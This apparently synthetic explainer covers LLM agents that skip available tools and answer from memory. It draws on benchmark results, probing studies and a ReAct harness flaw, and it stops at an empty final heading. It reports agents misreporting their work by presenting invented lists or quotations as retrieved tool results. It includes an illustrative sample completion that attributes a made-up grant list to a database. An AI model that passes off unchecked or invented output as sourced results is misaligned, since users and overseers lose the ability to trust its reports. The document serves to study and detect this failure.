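# Ungrounded answers from LLM agents that skip tool retrieval: how hallucinated lists arise and how to detect them

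## How an agent answers with and without looking something up

An AI agent is a large language model, a program that generates text, running in a loop in which it can call tools, read the results and then answer. The tools may be a web search, a company database or a calculator. Developers add them because a model on its own has only its parametric memory, which is whatever it can reproduce from its trained weights without consulting a source. That memory covers a very wide range of subjects, but it stops at some date and lacks most private records. The model also states poorly learned figures in the same confident prose as well-known ones.

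An agent with a search tool can still answer from parametric memory, and that answer can look exactly like one based on a search. The problem is worst for lists of papers, grants, products or court cases, because real and invented entries have the same format. In the textbook example from *Deeper Dive* (Moore, 2026), a research agent asked for ten scientific papers should call a literature search tool instead of generating the references from memory.

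### The loop, and where it stops early

A model cannot run anything. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for the company's Claude models, describes a division of labour in which the model only writes a request and other software acts on it. That other software is the harness. A full pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The user asks a question, and the harness sends it to the model together with descriptions of the available tools.
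2. The model either decides to call a tool or starts writing an answer.
3. If it decides to call, it writes a tool call: a structured request that names a tool and supplies arguments, such as a year or a customer number.
4. The harness reads the call and executes it.
5. The harness passes the output, the tool result, back to the model.
6. The model makes another call or writes the answer.

Along the way the harness can keep a trace, a record of the calls, results and messages in that run.

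OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for the GPT models, describes much the same sequence in five steps, the second of which is "receive a tool call from the model". This is the sequence when the model calls a tool. Under the default setting, "auto", the model may make zero, one or several calls, so it can also skip the intermediate steps and answer the question directly.

The harness also needs a rule for when to stop. The usual rule, described in Anthropic's *Agent loop*, is to repeat the cycle until the model produces a response with no tool calls, then deliver that response as the final result. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of bookkeeping tasks, used a harness with the same rule. In one run printed in the paper, the model made 41 tool calls over 18 turns, and the run ended on the 19th, when the model wrote a message without one. The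 run would have ended just as normally if the model had written such a message on its first turn. The rule doesn't check whether the question needed a lookup, so it treats an agent that never started searching the same as one that has finished.

A developer can prevent some ungrounded answers by forcing the model to call a tool. OpenAI's "required" setting forces at least one call, and another setting forces a call to a particular tool. Neither setting guarantees that the model will choose sensible arguments or use the result in its answer.

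The loop can also break after the model has decided to call a tool. A permission rule may block the call. According to Anthropic, the model then receives a rejection message in place of a result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Reporting the failure instead of guessing is called abstention. The loop doesn't enforce abstention, so the model can still answer from memory after a rejection. A run can also reach a limit before the search is finished. In Anthropic's agent software, a run that hits its turn limit ends with an error and no final response, so the failure is hard to miss. The harness that Benchek and colleagues used told the model to submit a final answer when its budget ran out, so an unfinished search could end in an ordinary-looking reply.

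A completed tool call does not show that the agent used the result correctly. Moore points out that requesting a tool, executing it successfully and using its result correctly are three different things.

### An invented example

Suppose a user asks an agent for every grant that a fictional small foundation made in 2025. The agent has a tool that queries the foundation's grants database, which holds seven grants for that year. The agent writes a list of ten grants, each with a recipient and an amount, without querying the database.

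Four of the ten grants listed are real and correct. Three correspond to the other three grants in the database but have the wrong amount or recipient. The last three do not exist. The message contains no tool call, so the harness accepts it as the final answer and the run ends without an error.

### Grounded is not the same as true

An item is grounded if a tool result the agent received in the same run supports it. Grounded and ungrounded items can each be true or false.

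| | Grounded | Ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | The database returned the grant, and the answer repeats it correctly. | The model remembered or guessed a real grant. Four of the ten items are here. |
| **False** | The database contains a typing error, and the answer copies it faithfully. | The model garbled a real grant or made one up. Six of the ten items are here. |

All ten items sit in the right-hand column, because no tool ran.

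True but ungrounded items occur in practice. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on questions about long conversation histories. Each model built a bank of memory entries from the conversations, then retrieved some of them to answer each question. Among the answers that a judging model marked correct, between 4.0 and 27.4 percent, depending on the model, had no support in the retrieved entries. For GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the stronger models tested, the figure was 9.3 percent. Grading on correctness alone would have passed all of these unsupported answers. Memory entries are not quite the same as database results, but they play the same part in the agent's loop.

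Grounded answers can also fail. In a similar test of memory systems, *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) reports that the SimpleMem system gave fully grounded answers 82.3 percent of the time, but answers that were both grounded and correct only 73.6 percent of the time. So in roughly nine answers out of a hundred, every checkable claim had a source but the answer was still wrong or incomplete. This can happen when an answer leaves out some of the requested items, which matters a lot for lists.

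The four true grants are still ungrounded, because the user asked what the database holds and the agent did not check. The agent produced them the same way as the six bad entries, and they look no different, so the only way to tell them apart is to query the database, as the agent was supposed to do. Memory also goes out of date. If the foundation cancels one of those grants next month, an agent will report the change only if it queries the database. The tool may also do more than fetch data. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) note in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* that an agent that bypasses its tools also bypasses security and audit controls.

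Research on customer service agents has found the same problem with actions. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) examine an airline agent that had to find and cancel two duplicate bookings among seven. A standard benchmark gave the run a perfect score because the booking database ended in the right state. Their own checker, which compares the trace with rules and an expected plan extracted from the agent's instructions and task, took points off. Some deductions were for style, but one was for never fetching the bookings again to confirm the cancellations, and a cancellation call can fail silently. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for any case where an agent reaches the correct end state while violating a mandatory constraint. The term also fits each of the four true grants, on a smaller scale.

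Answering from memory is not always a fault. A question about the capital of France needs no lookup, and Anthropic advises against using tools for general-knowledge questions. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), a test of 1,000 tasks in fields such as finance and medicine, counts needless calls as failures. Llama-3.1-8B called a tool on 98 percent of the 250 tasks that required none. Tool bypass therefore means answering without calling an available tool *that the question required*. Some requests are borderline, such as "name some foundations that fund malaria research", but a request for every grant in 2025 clearly requires a lookup.

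### Bypass and its neighbours

An agent can spoil a lookup in at least three other ways, and each calls for a different repair.

The model can call a tool that does not exist. For example, it might call "list_foundation_awards" when the harness offers a tool named "query_grants". No tool runs, and a well-built harness, such as one of the two that Benchek and colleagues tested, returns an error that the model can see.

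An agent can call the right tool with the wrong arguments, such as 2024 when the user meant another year. Every item in the list is then grounded, but the list answers a different question. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of work on agent failures, a common source of such errors is that models tend to make up a plausible value, instead of asking, when the user's request lacks one that the tool needs.

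The model can also misread a good result. For example, the query might return all seven grants, but the model copies the column of amounts requested instead of the amounts awarded.

Each of these three leaves evidence in the trace: a failed call, a call with the wrong year, or a result that contradicts the answer. Tool bypass leaves no call to inspect, so whoever reads the trace has to know that the agent should have made one.

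Published taxonomies differ in how they treat a missing tool call. Healy and colleagues, at Amazon, model the agent as choosing from the available functions or choosing none. They define five errors: a function outside the set, an inappropriate function, invalid arguments, missing arguments, and "Tool Bypass Error", which is output generated without using any available function. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, define "execution hallucinations" as claims to have completed steps that the agent never performed, but their two subtypes, choosing bad tools and filling in bad parameters, don't cover an agent that made no call. ToolScan, an older scheme summarised in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, lists seven error types, of which "insufficient API calls" is the closest to bypass. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) scores the sequence of tool calls separately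 from the final response and has a failure type for a missing required call.

Benchek and colleagues draw the finest distinctions. In "no tool used", the agent doesn't identify a tool for the action and relies solely on parametric knowledge. In "tool not used", it identifies the correct tool but doesn't call, load or execute it. In the grants example, the text before the list would separate the two. An agent that starts by listing grants belongs to "no tool used", while one that first writes "I will check the grants database" and then lists grants without checking belongs to "tool not used". Their taxonomy also has an overlapping entry under a different heading, "no information gathering", for an agent that never tries to search or retrieve any files.

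| Fault | Grants example | Healy and colleagues | Benchek and colleagues | Soni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool bypass | No query, ten grants from memory | Tool bypass | No tool used; tool not used | Tool-Skip |
| Non-existent tool | Call to "list_foundation_awards" | Function selection | Nearest: incorrect tool used | Tool-Skip, since no valid call runs |
| Wrong arguments | Query for 2024 | Parameter; completeness | Tool used incorrectly | No separate label |
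| Misread result | Requested amounts given as awarded | None: all five concern the call | Tool output misinterpretation | Nearest: Result-Ignore |

One further term cuts across these categories. If the agent had headed its list "According to the grants database", it would have committed fabricated tool use, which is reporting a tool-derived result when no tool ran. Soni saw this in two small models, which executed no clean calls yet sometimes introduced their figures with "Per" and a tool's name, and filed it under Tool-Skip. (With one of the two, the software that reads the calls may have been partly to blame.)

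The evidence conflicts on how common bypass is compared with the other faults. In Soni's test, skipping the tool was the most frequent of the three failures on tool-required tasks for 18 of the 19 models ranked, at rates from 11.8 to 28.5 percent. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 low-scoring runs by their three best models and found no tool-use failures of any kind. Their models were stronger, which may fully explain the difference, but the tasks also differed. Benchek's accounting tasks concern made-up companies whose files exist nowhere else, so a model can't answer from memory. Soni's concern things like share prices, for which a model can always produce a plausible figure. A small foundation's grants probably fall in between, because they are obscure enough for memory to be unreliable but ordinary enough for a model to produce something that sounds right.

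### Why a list is hard on its reader

A single wrong answer requires one check, but the list of ten grants contains at least ten separate claims, more if recipients and amounts are counted individually, and checking one reveals little about the others. A reader who checks one grant at random has a 40 percent chance of finding it correct, and a reader who checks two has about a 13 percent chance of finding both correct (4/10 × 3/9). In practice, readers are likely to check the grants they have already heard of, or accept them without checking, and those are the ones a model is most likely to have right.

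Because the request was for *every* grant, the list also implies that there are no others, and checking individual entries doesn't test that claim. If the agent had listed only the four real grants, each would match the foundation's records, but the reader would still be missing three of the seven and couldn't tell from the list.

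## Why a model answers without calling its search tool

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one. The model produces tool calls the same way. In many models a call begins with a special token reserved for that purpose, so the model searches if the software picks that token next and answers if it picks an ordinary word such as "Here". No separate component first checks whether the question needs a lookup.

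Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, express this choice as a single number:

$$P(\text{call}) = \frac{p(\text{tool token})}{p(\text{tool token}) + p(\text{best other token})}$$

For the request to list every grant the foundation made in 2025, a model might give the tool token a probability of 0.30 and the word "Here" 0.45, with the remaining 0.25 spread over other words. P(call), the tool token's share of the first two probabilities combined, is 0.30 / 0.75, or 0.40. Under greedy decoding, where the software always takes the most probable token, any value below 0.5 means no call, so the model begins its answer with "Here" and writes a list without searching.

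The formula compares the tool token only with the most likely alternative. If the most likely ordinary word has a probability of 0.05, greedy decoding picks a tool token with a probability of just 0.10, and P(call) is 0.67. Many agents instead sample, picking tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. The same question can then lead to a search in one run and a list from memory in the next, so a developer who tests a question once may never see the agent skip the search.

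How likely a model is to call its search tool depends on its training and on its context, including the question, the tool descriptions and the developer's instructions. Training often rewards a confident guess over an admission of ignorance, which makes the model more likely to answer without searching.

### Which questions need a search

Counting skipped searches requires a rule for when a search was needed. Earlier benchmarks mostly gave each question one label for all models, but Cheng and colleagues define need separately for each model, because a strong model may reliably answer a question that a weak one gets wrong. They ran each model ten times on each question without tools. If any of the ten answers was wrong, they counted a tool as necessary for that model and question. Then they offered the tool and recorded whether the model called it.

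The study tested four small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models had a search tool for the 817 factual questions in TruthfulQA and a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems, which ranged from "21 + 59" to long chains of operations.

The models skipped a necessary search on 15.9 to 20.1 percent of the TruthfulQA questions. That sounds modest, but most of the questions didn't need a search in the first place. Counted against those that did, the models skipped well over half:

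| Model | Questions needing a search | Search skipped | Questions not needing one | Searched anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 215 | 146 (68%) | 602 | 108 (18%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 153 (60%) | 561 | 189 (34%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 228 | 130 (57%) | 589 | 122 (21%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 222 | 164 (74%) | 595 | 104 (17%) |

All four models searched more often when they needed to, but not by much. Qwen3-4B searched on 40 percent of the questions that called for it and 34 percent of those that didn't. If a needless search counts as one error and a skipped search as another, every one of these models made more errors on TruthfulQA than it would have made by never searching at all. (Nobody should conclude that agents ought to stop searching. For the user who wants a list of grants, a needless search costs a few seconds and a skipped one ruins the answer.)

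The exact rates depend on how strict the test is. The average share of TruthfulQA questions needing a search is 28.2 percent with ten runs per question, 22.5 percent with five, and 31.4 percent with fifteen.

How often a model skips a necessary tool call varies with the task and the model, so a general reluctance to use tools doesn't explain the pattern. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B called the calculator unnecessarily on 38.2 percent of the problems and skipped a necessary call on only 3.5 percent. On TruthfulQA, it skipped necessary searches more often than it made unnecessary ones. Llama-3.2-3B skipped a necessary calculator call on 39.0 percent of the arithmetic problems.

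This definition of need covers only correctness, and a user of a database wants more than that. A model that could list all seven of the foundation's grants from memory in ten out of ten runs would not "need" the database under this definition, but its list would still be ungrounded.

### The knowing-doing gap

A model might skip a necessary search because its internal state doesn't reflect how weak its memory is on that question, or because the state does reflect this but the information doesn't affect the output. Cheng and colleagues used linear probes to try to distinguish between these two explanations.

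As a model processes a question, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each of those numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Using 70 percent of the questions, the researchers trained one probe to predict whether a question needed a tool (the need probe) and another to predict whether the model would call one (the action probe). They tested both probes on the remaining questions.

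The action probe worked well at most layers in nearly every model. The need probe worked well on arithmetic but less well on TruthfulQA, probably because hard multiplications look different from easy ones, while an obscure factual question may look just like a familiar one.

Each probe's weights also define a direction in the space of hidden states. One points from "no tool needed" to "tool needed", the other from "no call" to "call". If the need for a tool drove the call, the two directions should roughly coincide. They partly do in the middle layers of some models, but they are nearly perpendicular at the last token of the question in the late layers, which determine the next token. Probing the much larger Llama-3.1-70B gave the same result. At its final layer, the cosine similarity between the two directions was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA (1 means identical and 0 means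 perpendicular). A hidden state can therefore move far towards "tool needed" without moving towards "call". Almost any two unrelated directions are close to perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the result indicates a missing connection rather than a mechanism that suppresses the call.

The action direction influences behaviour. When the researchers pushed hidden states along it, Llama-3.1-8B searched on 98.4 percent of the TruthfulQA questions where it had skipped a necessary search, and Qwen3-8B on 66.2 percent. They had no comparable test for the need direction, because no output directly shows whether a model represents a need to search. Saying that a model "knows" it needs to search is therefore a loose way of saying that a trained classifier can extract a signal of that need.

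To locate the errors, Cheng and colleagues compared whether Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B needed a tool for each question, what the need probe predicted, and what the model did. In both models and on both tasks, by far the largest group of errors was cases where the probe correctly predicted whether a tool was needed but the model did the opposite, which they call the knowing-doing gap. Many of these errors occurred where the probe's output was close to 0 or 1, so they were not mostly borderline cases.

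They then used the need probe to control the model, forcing the tool token when the probe predicted a need and blocking it otherwise. On held-out questions, this cut the rate of mismatches (skipped and needless calls combined) by 35 to 77 percent. The last column below shows the mismatch rate each model would have had on the full question set if it had never called a tool.

| Model and task | Mismatch before | Mismatch after | Reduction | Never calling |
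|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 77% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 61% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 35% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 45% | 27.9% |

The most impressive result, Qwen3-8B's on arithmetic, is the least relevant to tool bypass because nearly all of the model's errors there were needless calls. Removing the calculator would have eliminated most of them. On TruthfulQA, the probe beats a policy of never searching by about 6 points for Qwen3-8B and 12 for Llama-3.1-8B. These gains are real but much smaller than the headline reduction suggests.

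The same numbers can be used to check where the errors arise. A model forced to follow the probe is wrong exactly when the probe is, so the improvement can only come from cases where the probe was right and the model acted against it. Those cases must make up at least 77 and 61 percent of the arithmetic errors, but the minimum on TruthfulQA is only 35 and 45 percent. The question-by-question comparison puts the share above half on TruthfulQA too, although it apparently included questions the probe was trained on, which makes a probe look more accurate. The evidence for a knowing-doing gap is strong for arithmetic and weaker for factual questions, which are more like requests for lists.

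*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) supports the general idea. A linear probe also detected usable signals in the model's hidden states that a tool was needed, including in cases where the model failed to act on them. Using the probe's prediction to write the opening of the model's response balanced accuracy and efficient tool use better than prompting alone or having the model reason before acting. Both studies' methods require access to the model's hidden states, which customers of closed commercial models generally don't have.

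### When agents stop using their tools

Short factual questions differ greatly from the research requests that produce long lists. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) tested agents on unsolved biomedical questions, giving them up to ten rounds with ten tools that query sources such as PubMed and clinical trial registries. On a main set of 1,969 questions and a harder track of 525, it measured the zero-tool rate, which is the share of questions on which the agent replied without calling any tool, and the share of non-attempts, where the agent didn't really try to answer.

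| Model | Zero-tool, main set | Non-attempts, main set | Zero-tool, harder track | Non-attempts, harder track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31.3% | 0.8% | 62.3% | 62.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 20.8% | 26.2% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.6 | 19.6% | 19.5% | 22.1% | 26.3% |

DeepSeek-V4 almost always attempted an answer on the main set, so it answered at least 30 percent of the questions entirely from memory, despite having ten databases available.

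On the harder track, GLM-5.1 replied to 65 percent of questions without calling a tool, but at least half of those replies were non-attempts, in which it declined to answer. Declining without searching is poor research, but it doesn't give the reader a false list, so the zero-tool rate is not the rate of invented answers. The model's zero-tool and non-attempt rates add up to more than 100 percent, so they must overlap on at least 34 percent of the questions, which is over half of the 65 percent.

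Why would an agent abandon its tools on the questions where it presumably needs them most? One possibility is that the tools don't help much. On the 657 questions that all three models had originally failed, GLM-5.1 solved 26.6 percent with tools and 30.8 percent without. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, solved 66.7 percent with tools and 60.8 percent without. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases. (With no known answers to compare against, Jeong had GLM-5.1 grade the replies, its own included, using a fixed checklist for each question.)

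Jeong also suggests that agents abandon search more often where the databases return few results. GLM-5.1's zero-tool rate was 10.5 percent in oncology and 43.9 percent in medical AI. But an agent that makes no calls gets no results, so poor results during the run can't be the cause. If the explanation is right, the cause must precede the run, such as an association learned in training between certain subjects and fruitless searches.

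Hard questions alone don't force a model to answer without searching. Qwen3.6's zero-tool rate rose by less than three points on the harder track, while the other two models' rates doubled or tripled.

### Too many searches and too few

An agent that always searches will never skip a needed search, so a low skip rate means little without the rate of needless searches. In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured both rates in R1-Searcher and Search-R1, two 7-billion-parameter models trained to use a search engine. They used questions that required several steps of reasoning and examined each step separately.

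A search step counted as over-search if the model could give an equivalent answer from memory. This applied to 20.2 percent of R1-Searcher's search steps and 27.7 percent of Search-R1's. A step without a search counted as under-search if the model's answer disagreed with GPT-4o's. The under-search rates were 63 percent for R1-Searcher and 34 percent for Search-R1.

R1-Searcher's under-search rate is two or three times its over-search rate, but that doesn't make under-search two or three times as common, because the under-search rate is a share of steps without a search, while the over-search rate is a share of steps with one. The under-search rate is also a generous estimate. It includes every wrong answer given without a search, even errors of logic that no search would have fixed, and it relies on GPT-4o as the authority on which answers are wrong. Still, on questions where R1-Searcher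 never searched, over 72 percent of its steps were wrong, so training a model to search evidently doesn't teach it when its memory is good enough.

Wu and colleagues reduced both errors a little by changing the training reward. They rewarded a correct answer only if the model also wrote its search queries with high confidence, measured by the probability of their least likely token. In a 3-billion-parameter model, over-search fell from 21.1 to 19.9 percent and under-search from 42.0 to 34.7 percent. In one example, the question was which country the football club Sul America Esporte Clube is from. A model trained with the usual reward reasoned from memory that the club was probably Brazilian and never gave a definite answer, while the model trained with the new reward searched and answered "Brazil".

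A model that rarely gives false direct answers can still call tools far too often. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zeng et al., 2026) reports results on When2Call, a benchmark where a model must choose between answering, calling a tool, asking for missing information and saying that it can't help. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave a false direct answer 1.3 percent of the time, compared with 5.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. But its rate of hallucinated tool use was 94.6 percent, compared with 10.1 percent for Claude. Qwen3 rarely answered wrongly from memory because it called a tool in almost every situation.

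A model that calls tools often can still skip necessary calls. In Soni's test, Llama-3.1-70B called a tool on 78 percent of the tasks that needed none, yet was scored as skipping the tool on 24.2 percent of the tasks that required one. Some of those skips may be refusals or malformed calls that never ran, since the label covers both. Larger models didn't reliably skip less often. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1 had a lower skip rate than the 70B version, at 20.6 percent. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the 32-billion-parameter version skipped least, at 12.1 percent, compared with 18.6 percent for the 72-billion-parameter version.

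### Does training for reasoning help?

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they act. The limited evidence doesn't suggest that this makes them more likely to search, even though the reasoning could identify the need for a search. In Soni's test, the reasoning model QwQ-32B skipped the tool on 16.0 percent of the tasks that required it, slightly more than the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size. This comparison covers only one pair of models, so it isn't conclusive.

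*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests how models respond when they lack the one tool a request requires. Models had either no tools at all or only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response was to admit that the tool was missing. A model failed if it made up a tool, often along with the tool's output, or misused the irrelevant one.

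Before extra training, Qwen2.5-7B failed 34.8 percent of the time when given no tool and 54.7 percent when given an irrelevant one. Training it on tool tasks without requiring it to reason before calling a tool raised these rates to 41.4 and 63.6 percent. Otherwise identical training that did require reasoning raised them to 90.2 and 100 percent. Training on school mathematics problems, which involve no tools, also increased failures.

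Small models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 also failed far more often than their ordinary counterparts. With no tool, their failure rates were 74.3 percent, against 34.8 percent for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, and 96.3 percent, against 62.5 percent for the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B. The effect was smaller in models with a reasoning mode that users can switch on and off. In Qwen3-32B, turning reasoning on raised failures from 5.1 to 8.8 percent with no tool and from 46.6 to 50.7 percent with an irrelevant one.

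More importantly, these experiments test what models do when the right tool is missing or the available tools are irrelevant, so they don't show whether reasoning makes a model skip a search tool it has. The reasoning-trained model improved from 13.6 to 23.5 percent on a standard test of tool calling, so it might well skip fewer calls when the right tool is available. The study does show that reasoning can make a model more likely to fabricate tool use when it should abstain.

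Zhou and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model directly on the four-way choice in When2Call. Overall accuracy rose from 69.4 to 72.5 percent, but false direct answers also rose, from 17.1 to 24.8 percent. The model also became more confident in its mistakes, with the share of wrong decisions made at low uncertainty rising from 34.5 to 70.2 percent. They measured uncertainty by perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own output. When they changed the reward to favour low uncertainty on right decisions and higher uncertainty on wrong ones, false direct answers fell to 5.1 percent. The training target therefore has a large effect on false direct answers, and overall accuracy can rise even when the model answers from memory more often.

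### Telling the model to search

The obvious remedy is to instruct the model to search. The instruction becomes part of the model's input, so it should make a search call more likely, but the model can still answer without searching unless a setting forces the call.

Models can skip their tools even when the prompt clearly instructs them to use them. Soni's sample prompt for finance questions lists nine tools, explains when to use each one, and orders the model to call the relevant tool for any specific value. It also includes the instruction "Do not answer from memory." The skip rates given earlier, which reached 28.5 percent, came from tests with prompts like this one. Soni didn't test a version without the instruction, so the results don't show how much it helped.

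Yin and colleagues compared results with and without an instruction, but in cases where the needed tool was missing. When they told their reasoning-trained model not to use tools it hadn't been given, its failure rate fell only from 90.2 to 87.5 percent with no tool available, and from 100 to 98.9 percent with only an irrelevant one. Further training on pairs of good and bad responses lowered the rates to 55.8 and 71.4 percent, but the model's score on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

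Asking a model whether it needs a tool before it answers can make it search less. In a side experiment, Cheng and colleagues had each model say "yes" or "no" to whether a tool was necessary before answering the question. The replies were a poor guide to actual need. Llama-3.1-8B said "no" to all 817 TruthfulQA questions and then never searched, whereas it had searched on 220 of them without the preliminary question. Having a "no" in the context makes a direct answer more likely.

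In *Amnesia Is All You Need*, Collie, a developer who works for the database company Neo4j, describes building a chatbot that plays the Roman philosopher Seneca and has tools for searching Seneca's writings. About two in three of its quotations were invented or heavily paraphrased. In one case, the chatbot's visible reasoning described in detail which search it would run, but it then answered without searching. Ordering it to call a search tool before every response didn't work, but a numbered procedure brought fabrication down to about half.

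Collie then added a passage telling the chatbot that its memory was unreliable, that it had fabricated quotations before, and that searching was the only way to know what Seneca wrote. None of the 63 quotations checked in first replies was fabricated. Collie argues that a model told "you are Seneca" answers as if Seneca's works were already in its memory, while telling it that its memory is faulty prompts it to search.

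This is an anecdote about one chatbot. The successful prompt also kept the order to search and the numbered procedure, so the new passage may work only in combination with them. The effect faded as conversations went on. In later rounds the chatbot fabricated on its first attempt more often than not, and some of its accurate quotations came from memory instead of from a search. Collie eventually added a reminder to every message and a program that compares each quotation with the tool results and sends the reply back if they don't match. When a reply was sent back, the chatbot produced properly sourced quotations every time.

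## How the surrounding software turns a planned call into an invented result

A model can write a correct search call and still produce a list from memory because the harness never runs the call. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, found this pattern in hundreds of runs and traced it to two design choices in the harness.

The harness used ReAct, a common design in which the model and the harness exchange plain text. The model writes a "Thought" line, then an "Action" line that names a tool and its arguments, and should then stop. The harness runs the tool and adds the output to the text as an "Observation", and the model continues until it writes a "Final Answer". *MCP-AgentBench* (2025), a benchmark that ran agents this way, kept the history as one growing string and sent it back to the model at every step.

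But in such text, a result and then an answer usually follow an action, so the model tends to keep writing. Unless something interrupts it, it can write both the action and the final answer in one completion (a single stretch of output) before any tool has run.

### A call that never runs

In the grants example, such a completion might look like this:

```
Thought: I need the foundation's 2025 grants, so I will query the database.
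Action: query_grants {"year": 2025}
Final Answer: According to the grants database, the foundation made
ten grants in 2025:
1. Harbour Literacy Project, $40,000
2. Eastfield Food Bank, $25,000
   (eight more)
```

The harness then handles the completion as follows:

1. Its parser, the part that picks out instructions from the model's text, checks for a "Final Answer" line before it looks for an action.
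2. It finds one and delivers the text after it to the user.
3. The run ends. The query on the line above never reaches the database.

Gurram's parser gave priority to the final answer in this way. The harness also set no stop sequence, a string that makes the software running the model cut off the output when it appears. Either choice alone might have been harmless. A parser that looked for actions first would have run the query, and a stop sequence right after the action would have stopped the model before it wrote "Final Answer".

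The user sees only the list, presented as coming from the database, so this is fabricated tool use. But the model did choose the right tool and the right year, so better judgement about when to search, the subject of the previous section, would not have changed the outcome.

### How often it happened

Gurram tested 13 models, nine proprietary and four with downloadable weights, on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The rate of fabricated tool use ranged from 0 percent for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5 percent for Hermes-3-8B. These rates are lower bounds because the fixed rule used to count fabrications missed about a third of the cases that a judging model flagged.

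The table shows eight of the models. Its last column uses the judging model's count, so it is not directly comparable with the column before it.

| Model | Runs without a call | Fabricated, share of all runs (fixed rule) | Fabricated, among runs without a call (judging model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-8B | 126 of 200 | 42.5% | 97 of 126 (77%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 190 of 200 | 38.5% | 131 of 190 (69%) |
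| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81 of 200 | 18.0% | 46 of 81 (57%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 120 of 200 | 14.5% | 29 of 120 (24%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30 of 200 | 11.0% | 28 of 30 (93%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28 of 200 | 10.5% | 24 of 28 (86%) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 2 of 200 | 0.5% | 1 of 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 0.0% | none |

Across all 13 models, the fabrication rate rose with the share of runs without a call, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would mean identical rankings). Some of this correlation follows from the definition, because a run can only count as fabricated if no tool returned anything. The last column is more informative. GPT-4o-mini often failed to run a call but seldom invented a result, while GPT-4.1-mini rarely failed to run one but nearly always invented a result when it did. Answers that didn't count as fabricated included refusals, empty replies, placeholders and statements of what the model intended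 to do.

The nine proprietary models had a total of 469 runs without a tool call. In 462 of these, the model had written an action and a final answer in the same completion. Gurram had not kept step-by-step logs for the other four models, so the same check wasn't possible for them. The judging model's counts add up to 272 fabricated answers among the 469 runs, or 58 percent.

The fabrication figures come from runs made for a different experiment, in which the harness replaced one argument of the model's first tool call with a wrong value. This made little difference to the figures, since a run without a call had no argument to replace. Gurram also counted fabrications with a separate program that checks each run against the correct tool results, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash the rate was 51 percent both with and without the replacement.

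The same experiment shows how a harness fault can make a model look better than it is. Gemini 2.0 Flash executed almost no calls, so hardly any wrong values reached a tool. As a result, it seemed to "reject" 95 percent of the wrong values in an earlier version of the analysis.

### The model or the harness?

Both the model and the harness affected how often tools were called. In the same harness, GPT-4o called a tool in every run and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 5 percent of runs. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61 percent of runs in this harness and in 93.5 percent when Gurram switched it to native function calling, where the model's calls arrive separately from its text. The switch may also have helped because native function calling normally supplies the parameters each tool accepts, while Gurram's text prompt listed only the tools.

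The rates therefore apply to particular pairings of model and harness, and they don't rank the models themselves. All 13 models are also old, dating from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations behind anything a developer would choose today. Any model that writes an action and an answer together will trigger the parser fault, whatever its age, but a current model is unlikely to do so in 95 percent of runs.

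Simulated tools could also have inflated the rates, so Gurram gave four OpenAI models the same 80 tasks twice, once with simulated tools and once with real ones (a web search, a Python interpreter, a calculator and a file reader). Over the 320 pairs of runs, the fabrication rate was 13.8 percent with simulated tools and 11.6 percent with real ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change with real tools runs from a fall of 5.6 points to a rise of 1.2, within the 10-point margin that Gurram had set in advance for calling the two conditions equivalent. GPT-4.1 was the exception, as its rate fell 8.8 points with real tools.

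This makes sense because a model that answers before any tool runs has no result to show whether the tool is real. In 23 of the 33 pairs with different outcomes, the two runs had already differed in whether they called a tool.

The pilot supports the claim that the problem persists with real tools, but it is weak evidence of how common the problem is in deployed agents. It used different tasks from the main study, including reasoning questions that may not have needed a tool, and it counted any confident answer without a successful call as fabricated. GPT-4o, which never fabricated in the main study, had a fabrication rate of 8.8 percent in the pilot with simulated tools.

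### Making the model wait for the result

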